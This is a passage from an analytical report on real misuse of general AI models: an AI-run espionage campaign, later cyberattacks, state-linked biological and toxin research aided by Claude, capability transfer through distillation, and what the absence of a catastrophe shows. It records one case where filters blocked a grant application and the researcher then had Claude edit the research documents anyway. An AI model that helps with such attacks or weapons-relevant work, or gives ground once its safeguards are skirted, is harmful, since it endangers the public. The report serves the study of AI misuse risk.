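People have already used general-purpose models in real attacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret.

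Anthropic attributed the attack to improvements in general intelligence, coding, independent work and tool use. This supports the view that hacking skill is a by-product of general progress, but it is the company's interpretation of a single campaign. It also doesn't separate the effects of general progress from those of any security training Claude had received.

By 2026, many more kinds of attacker were working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers ranged from a Russian espionage group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, to a politically motivated individual. In one case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. People still chose the targets, unlike in the Hugging Face attack.

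Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, so the attackers did all this with less capable ones. Its summary identifies those models only by family (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). If any of the attackers used Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, from which Anthropic reportedly withheld cyber training, that would be much stronger evidence that a real attack doesn't require specialised training.

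These cases don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number gives some idea of the scale, but it leaves out people Anthropic didn't notice or who used another developer's model. A ban also doesn't mean the user could have carried out a serious attack.

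General coding skill also helped people building conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, then test-fired one. The test appears to have failed. The group already had hardware and expertise, so it needed Claude's help with programming, not with how to build a whole weapon.

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says its own research found that this can help the imitating model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied conversations contain little about those subjects. This would be direct evidence of transfer from general reasoning, except that the imitating model may have learned about the subjects during pretraining and learned from distillation only how to use that knowledge. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in discouraging other companies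 from copying its models.

### Five biological research projects

Anthropic says tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company says it "cannot make that same assurance" about newer models, which can assist with a range of complex scientific work.

The September report describes five cases of research that could support weapons development.

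| Research | Claude's part | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents | None |
| Bird flu | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Opus 5 |
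| Animal venoms, with a stated medical aim | Helped build a catalogue of venom components and software to optimise them | None |
| Toxins, for a national research programme | Helped redesign toxins on a computer and write progress reports | None |

The people involved were working scientists whose research could also lead to treatments, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers use Claude for potentially dangerous work, but says they don't show that Claude is making a biological attack imminent. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

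The two cases with named models suggest that newer models do more of the scientific reasoning. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave the bird-flu researcher mainly clerical help, whereas Opus 5 supplied the poxvirus application's central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. But the tasks differed, and a complete application doesn't show that the experiments would work. The laboratory trial with beginners is also weak evidence about these users, because they had training and, in at least some cases, access to suitable laboratories.

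In both the venom and toxin projects, researchers used a general model to help with computational design. This fits the earlier expectation that general models would add to the danger in biology by working with specialised tools.

Opus 5 is named in only one of the five cases, and none involved a Fable or Mythos model. Anthropic says its filters limited the bird-flu researcher to its weakest models. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases in May, before it released Fable 5 or Opus 5. The near absence of the newest models is therefore very weak evidence of how much they could help.

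Anthropic decided which cases to publish and withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check how it judged the cases. The Indian Express reports a broader concern from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, that AI companies are deciding what counts as safe use without government oversight or public input.

### The absence of a catastrophe

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the general public, although it had matched the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in the UK institute's cyber tests. No known catastrophe followed, but a few months without one are weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the danger.

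Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks GPT-5.5 is equally likely to be harmless or to create a 10% chance of catastrophe each year. After six months without a catastrophe, the probability of the dangerous case falls only from 50% to about 49%. If the dangerous case meant a 90% chance each year, its probability would fall from 50% to about 24%. Six months without a catastrophe is therefore decent evidence against an almost certain disaster, but very weak evidence against a smaller risk that would still be unacceptable.

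GPT-5.5's default filters also kept the public from using some of the capabilities that testers had measured. Epoch AI thinks access restrictions are probably why the most capable models have so far mainly helped defenders, who have been disclosing and fixing many more serious vulnerabilities. A lack of disasters could therefore mean that the safeguards worked, that few people tried to cause one, or that the model was less dangerous than its scores suggested. Even a catastrophe would not have shown that general training was enough to produce dangerous capabilities, because GPT-5.5 may have been trained on hacking tasks.

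Failed and interrupted attempts would be more informative than successful ones because there are many more of them. If developers published how many serious attempts they detected with each model and how far each attempt got, outsiders could compare successive releases without waiting for a disaster. They would still need to know which models had been trained in the hazardous skill.
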